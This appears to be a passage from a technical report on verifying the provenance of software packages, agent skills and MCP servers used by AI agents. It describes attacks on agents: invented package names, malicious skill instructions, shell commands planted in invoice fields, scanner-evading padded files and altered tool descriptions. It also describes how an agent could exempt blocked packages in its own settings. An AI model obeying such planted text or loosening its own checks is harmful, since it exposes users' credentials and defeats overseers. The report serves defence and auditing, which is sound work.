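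Both studies also miss packages that an agent installs and then discards. If an agent tries three text-recognition packages and keeps one, the pull request shows only that one, although all three may have run code on the machine. The invoice agent opens no pull request, so neither study would have counted scantext. Only a log of the installs would show the auditor what the agent tried.

### Packages that do not exist

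Language models sometimes invent package names. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new project's first upload.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions, then checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions named packages that did not exist. In an earlier study using the same questions, models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 5.2% if commercial and 21.7% if open. The open model in the new test did about as well as the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could catch users of several companies' models.

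Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and the rate was no higher for names on a list that Churilov had accidentally made public. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. After the test, someone registered another of the suggested names with malware.

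The models in this test only wrote answers. An agent that runs the install command will learn immediately if a package doesn't exist, and the failed install does no harm in itself. The danger is a name that exists but belongs to someone else. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier checked 823 package names from coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 as invented. About half of those did exist on PyPI, including "pil" and "skimage", although the well-known projects are called Pillow and scikit-image. The classifier flagged these because of suspicious metadata, which doesn't prove that the packages are harmful.

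Provenance is nearly useless when an agent invents a package name. It exposes an impostor only to someone who knows which repository the package should come from, and an invented package has no such repository. An attacker who registers the name can publish a genuine provenance record from their own repository.

### Valid records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, all with valid provenance. According to SLSA's account, a misconfigured workflow first ran an outsider's code with the privileges of TanStack's own repository. That code planted files in a cache. When the release workflow later reused the cache, the planted code took the workflow's identity token and published straight to npm. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers.

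The records correctly listed the builder, repository and workflow used, so a harness that checked them against a sensible policy would have let the packages through.

Several press reports said that the packages had SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a build service that met Level 3's isolation requirements would have blocked the planted cache. The correction is fair, but Level 3 would not have fixed the misconfigured workflow, which is outside SLSA's scope and which attackers could exploit in other ways. The confusion also shows how easily people can mistake a valid signature for proof of a high SLSA level.

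Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed, which was a clue outside the provenance. They failed because a test caught a problem, but by then the attackers already had the token. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, shows a better use for these records. Attackers hijacked the project's own workflow to release versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which had valid attestations. They later used a leaked token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had none. According to Nesbitt, this difference let investigators separate the token uploads from the workflow releases. Steindler's conference talk, *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven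 Central, and RubyGems*, also presents attestations as helpful in the response.

An auditor could reason the same way about the invoice agent, but only for packages that normally have records. Santos-Grueiro examined npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that 17.5% of the attacked packages had carried provenance or used a trusted publisher before the attack. For the rest, a missing record would have been normal. The advisories also cover 119 malicious versions that attackers released through a project's own trusted publisher, as happened at TanStack.

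### Requiring the expected record

Since most packages have no record, an overseer could start with a milder rule and refuse a release only if its evidence is weaker than an earlier release's. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered this as an option since November 2025. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases published with stolen credentials and found that the rule would have flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages with no earlier record for comparison. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, mostly because the rule doesn't check which repository a record names.

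The rule blocks legitimate packages too. With it switched on, pnpm failed to install 1.6% of 1,000 popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Most of the failures among popular packages came from one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. In response, 994 public repositories have exempted that version by name. An agent that hits the same error has the same reason to add an exemption. If it can edit the settings file, it can also exempt any other package the rule blocks.

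A policy can instead name the workflow that should have produced each package. But a signing certificate often includes the release's tag, which changes with each release. Santos-Grueiro found that checking the full identity would raise an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. Either check would have accepted the TanStack packages.

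Registries can block some malicious releases before anyone installs them. npm and crates.io have a setting that lets a project refuse uploads made with a stored token, and it would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases. In the other 21, the attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account, so they could have turned it off.

### Rebuilding the package

A rebuilder builds a package again from its public source, on separate machines, and compares the result with the published file. SLSA recommends this in addition to provenance. A rebuilder would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so the packages it built would have differed from the malicious ones.

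Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically. For packages without provenance, between 53% and 87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published version, depending on the registry. They counted a match even if the files differed in minor ways, such as timestamps or documentation. If the packages they could not rebuild also count as failures, the overall range is 25% to 80%. In a separate test on 600 packages, their system matched 55%, and Google's existing OSS Rebuild service matched 26%.

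A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Most mismatches the researchers traced had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, or files that the release workflow generated or changed. Compiled code is especially hard to reproduce, and scantext very likely contains some because it has to process images quickly.

Using a provenance record to find a package's source, instead of searching for it, raised the share of rebuilds that matched the published package by at most 3.6 percentage points. Packages with records matched much more often than those without, but mostly because the projects that publish records also have tidier builds. Some records also lead to the wrong commit. If a workflow edits the source before publishing, the record may name the commit that started the workflow rather than the one that went into the package.

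A successful rebuild gives an overseer good evidence that nobody tampered with the build, but a failed one justifies little more than a closer look. A rebuild also can't reveal malicious code that was already in the source.

### Waiting before installing

Malicious releases of established packages are usually removed quickly, after a median of 3.1 hours in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. pnpm's rule about weaker evidence would have flagged all five that lasted beyond the first day, so combining it with the one-day rule would have stopped all 41. However, these attackers were not trying to get past either rule.

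None of the 41 came from a hijacked workflow, but a wait would probably have helped against the TanStack attack as well, because its protection doesn't depend on the quality of the attacker's provenance records.

The delay causes an agent little trouble, since it can usually install the previous version. The main exception is an urgent security fix, and some tools can lift the wait for those. Waiting relies on other people to find the problem. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript development, argues that a delay gives researchers and automated scanners time to catch a bad release. They are more likely to be watching a popular library than an obscure package under an invented name, so such a package could be months old and still malicious.

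Installers have adopted waiting periods quickly. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that more tools added them than any other new feature over sixteen weeks in 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, made a three-day wait its default in August. pnpm currently waits one day by default, but it makes an exception when no older version fits the request, unless an overseer has set the period explicitly.

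A setting can also fail silently. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 at Nx, a project that makes build tools. Nx had configured a seven-day wait, but it used an old version of pnpm that did not support the setting and ignored it. A contributor installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published, and the credentials it stole contributed to a malicious release of one of Nx's own products a week later. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting. An overseer whose agents use other versions should check that the wait works by trying to install a newly published package.

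The registries are also adding delays. npm scans new releases for malware, and a project can hold a release until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve such a release only after the scan has finished. That would help against an attacker with a stolen upload token, but less against one who controls the maintainer's account and can also approve the release.

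### Install scripts and package proxies

Many packages can run a script when they are installed, before the agent uses them. Attackers used one to steal credentials in an earlier attack on Nx in August 2025. npm 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026. According to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026), it skips these scripts unless the project has approved them. npm 12 also blocks packages fetched directly from a code repository or a web address instead of the registry.

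This is a sensible default, but it would do little to protect the invoice agent. Python's pip may run a package's build code just to find out what else the package needs, and that code has all the permissions of the user who ran pip. Malicious code can also be in the library itself and run when the agent reads its first invoice. With npm, approving a script takes one command, which an agent with a shell can run itself.

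Most of these remedies share the weakness of being settings on a machine that the agent controls. A package proxy avoids this because the agent can't edit its rules. The proxy is a server, run by the company, that fetches packages from the public registries and passes them to the agents. It can enforce a waiting period, check signatures, look up known vulnerabilities and refuse unapproved package names. It can also log every package that each agent requests, including those the agent discards a minute later.

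*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) warns that a registry's guarantees do not automatically carry over to mirrors and corporate proxies. A proxy that strips out the attestations, or serves a file without checking it, gives the auditor less assurance than the registry would. The proxy should verify each package on arrival and keep the verification record with the file.

The harness must also block every other way to fetch a package, but the accounts manager gave the invoice agent unrestricted internet access. Even if those routes are blocked, an agent that can't install scantext may write its own text-recognition code or send the scans to a remote server. Either would leave the auditor with less to check than scantext's signed record.

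## Can the origin of an agent skill be verified?

The invoice skill is a folder of files, so its author could compute a digest and sign it, as scantext's maintainers did for their package. Existing tools for recording where a skill came from work reasonably well for the files in the folder. But a skill consists mainly of written instructions, which take effect when the model reads them and can send the agent anywhere, including to files that nobody has signed.

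### How an agent finds, loads and follows a skill

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a SKILL.md file has a short header followed by free text. The header must include a name and description. It can also include a licence, a note on compatibility, a list of tools that the skill may use without asking, and any other labels. The format has no field for a signature, a digest or a source. The specification's example includes an "author" label, but the skill's author can type any name there.

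Suppose that the invoice skill also contains a script that tidies up suppliers' names. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes the loading process, which for the invoice agent would go like this:

1. The agent finds the skill in a registry and copies the folder to the place where its harness looks for skills.
2. At startup, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any request.
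3. The manager's request matches the skill's description, so the model reads SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command.
4. The full text of SKILL.md now sits beside the manager's instructions, and the model follows both. If the text refers to other documents in the folder, the model can read those too.
5. If the text calls for the script, the model runs it and sees only the output.

The agent therefore runs the script without reading it, so an overseer can't count on the model to notice anything odd in the code. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists two more weaknesses. Skill names have no publisher prefix, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one. SKILL.md can contain syntax that runs a command as soon as the skill loads.

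### Why the prose matters as much as the scripts

Many skills contain no executable code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found executable code in 44.3%. They also cite a study of malicious skills in which 84.2% of the malicious behaviour was in SKILL.md rather than in code, so a scanner that examines only scripts would miss most of it.

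Some skills come with an installer script, usually install.sh, which the harness does not run automatically. But the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. Li and colleagues searched both files for risky install commands, such as one that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. They estimate that 40 skills had such a command in the installer, 266 had one in the installation section of SKILL.md, and 910 had one somewhere in SKILL.md. The commands were 6.6 to 22.8 times as common in SKILL.md as in the installers. They run only if the model issues them, so the figures measure exposure, not attacks.

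Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* that an agent can run text from a skill as a shell command. They asked OpenClaw to use a skill and follow its instructions. The skill's list of inputs gave a value for the argv field, and the agent ran that value in the shell. The test command only wrote a harmless marker, but an attacker could have put any other command there.

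### A record inside the skill

In April 2026 GitHub launched gh skill, a command for finding, installing, updating and publishing skills. When it installs a skill, it writes the skill's origin into the header of SKILL.md. With the field names that *gh agent skill management* lists, the invoice skill's header might look like this:

```
name:               invoice-helper
description:        Turns scanned invoices into spreadsheet rows
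metadata
  github-repo:      finance-skills/invoices
  github-path:      skills/invoice-helper
  github-ref:       v1.3.0
  github-tree-sha:  4c1d...7a
```

The last line is the digest of the skill's folder in the repository. GitHub calls this portable provenance because the record stays with the skill when a person or an agent copies the folder elsewhere.

The record is unsigned. Neither the announcement nor the manual page for GitHub's *gh skill install* mentions a signature, and none of the command's options checks for one. GitHub signs attestations for releases, and a separate command, *gh release verify*, can check them. But an attestation covers the release on GitHub, while the agent follows the copy on its own machine.

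An agent that can write to the skill's folder can therefore rewrite the record. It may have an innocent reason to edit the folder, since Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) looks forward to agents that create and edit skills on their own. If gh skill works as documented, such edits could have several effects:

- If the agent changes the instructions and leaves the record alone, the skill will still appear to be version 1.3.0. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the update command compares the digest in the header with the repository, so it would not notice the change.
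- If the agent changes the repository in the record, the next update will come from the new repository. A malicious skill could tell the agent to make this edit to a different skill.
- If the agent marks the skill as pinned, the update command will skip it, and any flaws will stay.

The auditor can still download version 1.3.0 and compare it with the installed folder, ignoring the lines that gh skill added. A match shows that the files are the same as a public version, though not that the agent got them from there on Monday.

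Keeping the record outside the skill would be safer. Vercel's installer, skills, uses a separate file, which its *lock files* documentation recommends keeping under version control so that later edits appear in the history. An agent with access to the whole project can change that file too, so the record is best kept where only the harness can write.

An overseer who uses gh skill should at least pin each skill to a commit. Otherwise the command installs the latest tagged release or, if there is none, whatever is on the repository's default branch that day. GitHub doesn't verify the skills and warns that they may contain hidden instructions. It recommends reading a skill before installing it and provides a preview command, but an agent can install a skill without previewing it.

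### A signature over the whole folder

NVIDIA puts its signature in a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top of the skill's folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers everything else in the folder, including SKILL.md, the scripts and any reference documents. Strict verification fails if someone changes or adds a file. An option lets the verifier ignore added files, but an overseer should probably leave it off, because the model can read any document in the folder.

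The signature comes at the end of a longer process, which NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out:

1. Automatic checks look for risky behaviour, licence problems, personal data and deceptive Unicode characters.
2. A comparison with the existing catalogue looks for skills that do the same thing.
3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill. NVIDIA considers a skill that doesn't improve the results unready for release, however secure it is.
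4. The author completes a card that states the skill's owner, purpose, licence and known risks, and someone reviews it.
5. NVIDIA signs the folder.

Because signing comes last, the signature identifies the version that went through the checks. However, the signature covers the whole folder, while the security scan leaves out some parts, including the evaluation files. A file in one of those parts could have a valid signature without being scanned. NVIDIA acknowledges that signing "does not prove a skill is safe."

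NVIDIA leaves it to users, or their automated build systems, to check the signature before installation. The check requires NVIDIA's certificate, which NVIDIA tells users to download from its skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the certificate along with the skills and signatures. An overseer should download the certificate once and store it where the agent can't change it.

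NVIDIA's method also conflicts with GitHub's. NVIDIA recommends verifying the folder after installation, but gh skill adds lines to SKILL.md when it installs a skill. A signed skill installed this way should therefore fail the check, even if nobody has tampered with it. The overseer would have to verify the skill before installing it or use another installation method.

### Checking the skill every time it loads

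*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a research system that makes the harness check a skill in three stages before the model reads it. Neither GitHub nor NVIDIA makes the harness do this check.

In the submission stage, a developer registers a skill and lists the tools and data it needs. SIGIL identifies the skill by a hash of its content, the developer, the previous version and the time. At least five auditors then put down a deposit and review the skill using any methods they choose.

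In the anchoring stage, the auditors' votes count in proportion to their reputations, and abstentions don't count:

safety score = reputation of those who vote "safe" ÷ reputation of all who vote "safe" or "unsafe"

With the suggested settings, SIGIL approves a skill that scores at least 0.6. If auditors with reputations of 800 and 400 vote "safe" and three others with a combined reputation of 800 vote "unsafe", the score is 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6, and the skill just passes. SIGIL then adds the skill to a registry in which later changes can be detected. If the developer wants to keep the content private, SIGIL adds only the skill's digest. A new version needs a new audit.

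In the invocation stage, a loader gets the approved version of the skill from the registry or compares a local copy with the registered digest. It also checks the skill's permissions against what the user allows. The loader passes the skill's text to the model only after these checks, and the model can choose the skill but can't skip them.

To test the loader, the researchers altered 50 clean skills in five ways each, and the loader rejected all 250 altered copies. Loading took 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on the kind of database or blockchain behind the registry. Almost all of that time was spent querying the registry. The delay is too short to justify skipping the check.

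The audit is harder to evaluate. The researchers collected 1,079 skills, classified 779 as malicious and 300 as benign, and had six scanning methods vote on each. The combined vote was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the best single method. It approved 1.5% of the malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of the benign ones. But the researchers tested a fixed vote among six methods, not a committee of auditors with deposits and reputations. They had also used scanners to help find candidates for the collection, so the methods may do worse on skills from elsewhere.

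SIGIL assumes that honest auditors always hold most of the reputation. Auditors earn a reward for voting with the majority and lose money for voting against it. Shen and colleagues prove that honest voting pays best under these rules, but their proof assumes that the other auditors are honest. If colluding auditors held the majority, honest auditors would lose money, at least until new evidence overturned the verdict.

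A dishonest minority of auditors seems manageable. In a simulation where 40% of auditors were malicious, 0.84% of malicious skills passed when new auditors started with little reputation, and 4.95% passed when they started with three times as much. But honest auditors who rely on similar scanners can make the same mistakes, and an auditor with a better scanner would then be fined for disagreeing. The number of reviews would also be a problem. Shen and colleagues cite a study that collected 238,180 different skills. Having five auditors check each one would take about 1.2 million reviews, plus more for every update.

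The loader also has to be the only way for a skill to reach the model, which is hard to ensure if the agent has a shell. An agent that downloads a folder and opens SKILL.md has in effect loaded the skill, whether or not SIGIL approved it. The harness would also need to restrict what the agent can download and read.

| | gh skill | NVIDIA's signature | SIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the record? | In SKILL.md | In a separate file in the folder | In an outside registry |
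| Who vouches for the skill? | Nobody | NVIDIA | A committee of auditors |
| When does anyone check it? | When someone asks for updates | When a user chooses to verify it | Every time the loader loads it |
| What if the agent edits the instructions? | The update command probably misses it | Strict verification fails | The loader refuses the edited copy |

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In February 2026 the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and other utilities, and their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first. Mac users had to paste a command from a text-sharing site into the terminal, while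 Windows users had to open a password-protected archive, which automatic antivirus scanners couldn't inspect. Both methods installed malware that stole passwords and keys, potentially including those the agent used.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills with two tools, VirusTotal and ClawScan. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub still had not blocked between February and May 2026:

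- Two fake trading assistants used the same prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc to install malware. One of them had passed ClawHub's automatic audit.
- A third skill hid its malicious command at the top of a README file and padded the file with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.
- A skill called money-radar gave financial advice that always led to the publisher's own affiliate links.
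- A skill called letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, so that the operator could profit from the launch of a new token.

ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 gives no total for the skills it examined, so these cases don't show how often the scanners fail. As a rough guess, a better audit with the error rates from SIGIL's tests would have admitted about 5 of the 341 malicious skills in the February registry and refused about 114 of the 2,516 others.

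As with the fake anti-spyware program SpySheriff, checking for a valid signature would not have exposed any of these skills, because the attackers could have signed them. A list of trusted publishers would have been more useful, but ClawHub's skills come from 17,130 authors, and most overseers would recognise hardly any of them. An overseer who allowed only familiar authors would exclude most of the registry.

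### Old flaws in genuine skills

A skill by an honest author can still be dangerous. Li and colleagues could determine the package versions used by 3,128 of ClawHub's skills, and 49.6% of these skills depended on a version with a known vulnerability. Those 1,555 skills make up 3.2% of the registry, since most skills don't declare any packages. Among the vulnerable skills, 78.3% had at least one flaw that was already public when the author published the skill. This figure is probably too high, because some authors gave only a package's name and the scanner chose the version. It fell to 57.1% when the researchers counted only versions that skill authors had specified.

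Most of the vulnerable dependencies pinned to exact versions in Python skills came from five people who had published lists of everything installed on their own computers. One of them copied the same list into 40 skills. Copying is common across ClawHub, where the researchers found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills. About a fifth of these groups included copies by different authors. A signature on a copied skill identifies the person who republished it, who may not have written any of it.

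The 49.6% figure also overstates the danger, because input from the agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Skill authors' own scripts were a bigger problem. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 flaws in skill authors' code that they tested in a sandbox. Provenance checks would miss these flaws, just as they miss outdated packages.

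### What happens to the origin after loading

Even if the harness has confirmed who wrote the invoice skill, that information is usually lost once the model reads the text. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues tested 11 open-source agents by planting marked text in skills and tracing where it ended up. They found 104 ways for a skill's text to cause a harmful action, such as running a command or disclosing a file. They also ran 633 real skills on these agents, and in 25.1% of 2,963 trials the agent used one of these vulnerable routes. Many skills have good reasons to run commands or open files, so using such a route doesn't show that a skill is malicious. But small edits turned 15 of these skills into working attacks.

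Text seems to have more influence on an agent when it arrives as a skill. The researchers took 104 attacks that had worked as skills and pasted the same instructions into an ordinary message, where only 33 (31.7%) worked. One reason may be that some harnesses tell the model to follow a skill that matches the task. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because agents behave differently from run to run and some of the selected attacks might also have failed if repeated as skills. The comparison also covered only one model.

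None of the 11 agents tracks whether part of a command came from the user or from a skill. Three have approval rules for skills, but those rules only reduce what needs approval. Qwen Code automatically approves the tools listed in a skill's header, so a stranger who writes a skill can exempt those tools from approval. OpenClaw has a setting that trusts any program bundled with an installed skill. Pochi treats loading a skill as reading a file and allows it without asking. Approval settings helped in other cases, but 31 of the 89 attacks that the researchers could test under the strictest settings still worked.

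On Tuesday, the auditor may therefore be able to tell from the harness's log that the agent uploaded a file, but not whether the manager's request or the invoice skill prompted the upload.

### Signed instructions to fetch unsigned content

Suppose now that the invoice skill has a valid signature, has passed an audit and hasn't changed since. Its SKILL.md contains this line:

> Before you start, download the latest supplier layouts from our website and follow the notes in them.

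The signature covers this sentence but not the layouts or the notes. Whoever controls the website can replace them at any time without changing the skill's digest, signature or registry entry. On Tuesday the auditor would find an intact skill with a valid signature, even though the agent had followed instructions the signer might never have seen.

A package's build can also download unsigned files, but the maintainers sign the finished package afterward, so the signature at least covers the result. A skill downloads files after it is signed, on the user's machine, and the result can be different each time.

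Attackers have already used downloads to change what a published skill does. Unit 42 notes that the early ClawHub attacks used text-sharing sites, which let attackers switch to new malware without editing the skill itself. The money-radar skill downloaded a list of about 60 financial products every time an agent used it, so its publisher could change the agent's recommendations by editing one file. A reviewer who followed such a link would see only that day's version. SIGIL would not have detected these changes, because its loader checks the skill but not what the skill downloads.

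Honest authors also write such instructions. Li and colleagues confirmed that 445 skills on ClawHub, almost 1% of the total, include a command in SKILL.md that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become dangerous if something it relies on changes. Some skills exist only to download content. For example, *fetch* (2026) on skills.sh reads web pages for an agent, and its page shows a warning from the security company Snyk about an "unverifiable external dependency".

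The invoices raise a similar problem. A signed skill may tell the agent to pass the supplier's name from an invoice to a script, but an attacker could write a shell command in place of the name. Li and colleagues tried this kind of attack on 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, using gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The planted command ran in 97 of them, nearly always because the agent's own shell executed it before the skill started. When the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that starts programs without a shell, only 10 worked. Changing how the harness runs commands therefore stopped far more of these attacks than signing the skills could have.

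### Pinning the downloads or forbidding them

A skill's author can extend the skill's signature to a downloaded file by pinning it. The author writes the file's digest next to its address in SKILL.md, and the harness rejects any file that doesn't match. The signature covers the digest, so it indirectly covers the file. The harness must make the comparison itself, because a model told to check the digest may not do so. A lockfile in the skill's folder can pin packages in the same way, but 69.6% of the skills on ClawHub that use npm packages don't have one.

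With pinning, every change to the downloaded file requires a new version of the skill, a new signature and ideally a new review. Many skill authors won't keep up. Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues found that skill authors had fixed only 1.7% of the known vulnerabilities, even though 55% of the affected skills had received a new version in the meantime. They also cite research that found fewer outdated and vulnerable packages in projects that did not pin them. A pinned script can also download something else, which the author would have to pin too.

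Pinning also doesn't work for information that has to be current, such as exchange rates. A script in the signed folder can instead download the rate and return only a number. The model receives that number and not the web page, so the website could give it a wrong rate but not new instructions.

The overseer can instead forbid all downloads. Skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access and can't install packages, so a signature on the folder covers nearly everything the skill can contribute. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. A ban would have made more work for the accounts manager, who would have had to install scantext in advance and supply the exchange rates by hand. It also wouldn't protect the agent from anything harmful in the skill's own text.

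A compromise is to allow downloads from a short list of addresses and have the harness save a copy of each file before the model reads it. This would not stop the website's owner from changing the supplier layouts, but the auditor could see exactly what the agent had read. The manager's harness saved no copies on Monday, so the auditor can download the layouts again on Tuesday but cannot tell whether they are the ones the agent read.

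## What can be recorded about a tool that runs on someone else's server?

When a skill downloads files, they reach the agent's machine, where the harness could save a copy. But the currency server's code stays with its operator, here given the invented name Ratehouse. An auditor therefore has no file to hash and must rely on indirect evidence, most of which is not about the code that ran.

### What passes between the agent and the server

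Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, sets out the exchange. For the invoice agent it goes like this:

1. The harness asks Ratehouse's server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each one. Here there is a single tool, "convert", which takes an amount and two currency codes. The harness shows this to the model.
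3. The model decides to use the tool, and the harness sends the amount from the invoice.
4. The server runs whatever code it has at that moment and returns a result, which the model reads.

The operator writes everything in the list. A server may also give its own name and version, but *mcp_types*, the documentation for an official Model Context Protocol library, describes these as "self-reported and unverified".

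A server's list of tools can change at any time. Servers are supposed to announce changes, but since the revision described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), they notify only clients that have asked. A server may also show different tools to callers with different permissions. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the list can depend on which features the client declares. It reports 31,326 active entries in the official MCP Registry with an address that a client could try.

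An auditor who connects to Ratehouse on Tuesday from another account may see a different list from the one the agent received on Monday. The harness should therefore save the list exactly as the agent received it, along with every call and result.

### The server's address and certificate

The harness can record which address it connected to, and the server's certificate shows that it reached whoever controls that domain. This protects the invoices from eavesdroppers in transit. But the certificate check would still succeed if Ratehouse replaced all of its code, handed the service to a contractor or sold the domain. Operators renew certificates routinely, so a new one is only weak evidence of such a change.

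The server may also disappear before an auditor can connect to it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers, and 193 of the 464 it had confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. Many were probably temporary servers, started for a single job. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

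### The publisher's identity

The official MCP Registry, a public list of servers, is backed by companies including Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft and is still in preview. Its publishing rules make it hard for a stranger to publish as Ratehouse. To use a name that begins with "io.github.ratehouse", a publisher must log in to GitHub as the ratehouse account or as an owner of the ratehouse organisation. To use the company's own domain, a publisher must put a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, according to the Model Context Protocol's instructions on authentication.

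But the registry checks only the name. Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers says the registry "does not verify that you control the remote URL". The registry once required the address to match the publisher's name, but the project dropped that rule in November 2025 when it accepted joelverhagen's code change, *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (2025). Ratehouse can now list a server that another company runs, and a stranger can list Ratehouse's server under the stranger's own name. Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* shows that the entry for a hosted server gives its address and how to connect, but no digest of any code.

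Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared all the versions in the registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had changed hosts under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these changes were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The harness should treat a new host as a new server and ask for approval again.

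### A digest of the tool descriptions

When the overseer approves a server, the harness can compute a digest of each tool's name, description and input format, then recompute it each time it fetches the server's tool list. If a digest has changed, the harness blocks the tool until someone approves the new text. To avoid false alarms, the harness has to connect with the same permissions and declare the same features every time. It also has to fetch the list itself rather than wait for the operator to announce a change, since a dishonest operator wouldn't.

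This is worth doing because the model reads the description and may follow it, as it would a skill. Suppose Ratehouse rewrote its description to ask for the supplier's bank details "for verification". The agent might send them, but the digest would no longer match. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, uses the term "rug pull" for a trusted server becoming malicious. It reports that, as of March 2026, MCP clients did not alert users to changed tool definitions.

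Openly malicious tool descriptions seem to be rare. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in these descriptions and found none. However, the search would have missed disguised instructions and couldn't cover servers whose operators publish no code.

Pinning descriptions requires a fresh approval whenever one changes, and the number of these approvals is hard to estimate. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 registry entries for 89 days. Within 30 days, the description had changed in 3.3% of entries, and something in the entry had changed in 11.9%. But the registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and the text that the model reads can change separately. Liu and colleagues looked at the tools themselves in 515 servers published through npm. By the latest version, developers had modified or dropped 54.6%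 of the original tools, though some servers had gone through many versions.

Kraishan reports that 51.1% of servers changed what they advertise, about twice Bharti's figure, but this counts only servers that had published more than one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, it is 21%, close to the roughly 25% that Bharti saw change at least once.

New servers change most often. In a group of servers that Bharti could follow from the start, the rate of changes to registry entries fell by about two-thirds between the first week and the tenth. An agent that often tries new servers would therefore produce more requests for approval, and a manager who gets too many will probably stop reading them.

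### When the code changes and the description doesn't

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a mail service. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it copied an official library of the same name. Koi Security, which exposed the package as malicious, says every version up to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address. OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware, published an entry on the package nine days later (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

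Koi Security found no other change in that version, so a digest of the tool descriptions would have stayed the same. But users ran postmark-mcp on their own machines, so they could have pinned version 1.0.15, and investigators could compare the two versions and find the added line. If the developer had offered it as a hosted server, every user would have switched to the new code at once. Users could not have kept the old version, and investigators would have had no file to examine.

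The overseer can instead test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes sending a set of test queries when the overseer approves a tool and storing the answers. Later, the verifier repeats a secret random selection of the queries and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In retests of 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, 7 gave different responses even though the versions were pinned.

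In one test, an agent received secretly altered tools. The check reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. Two altered tools passed every time because none of the stored queries triggered the altered behavior.

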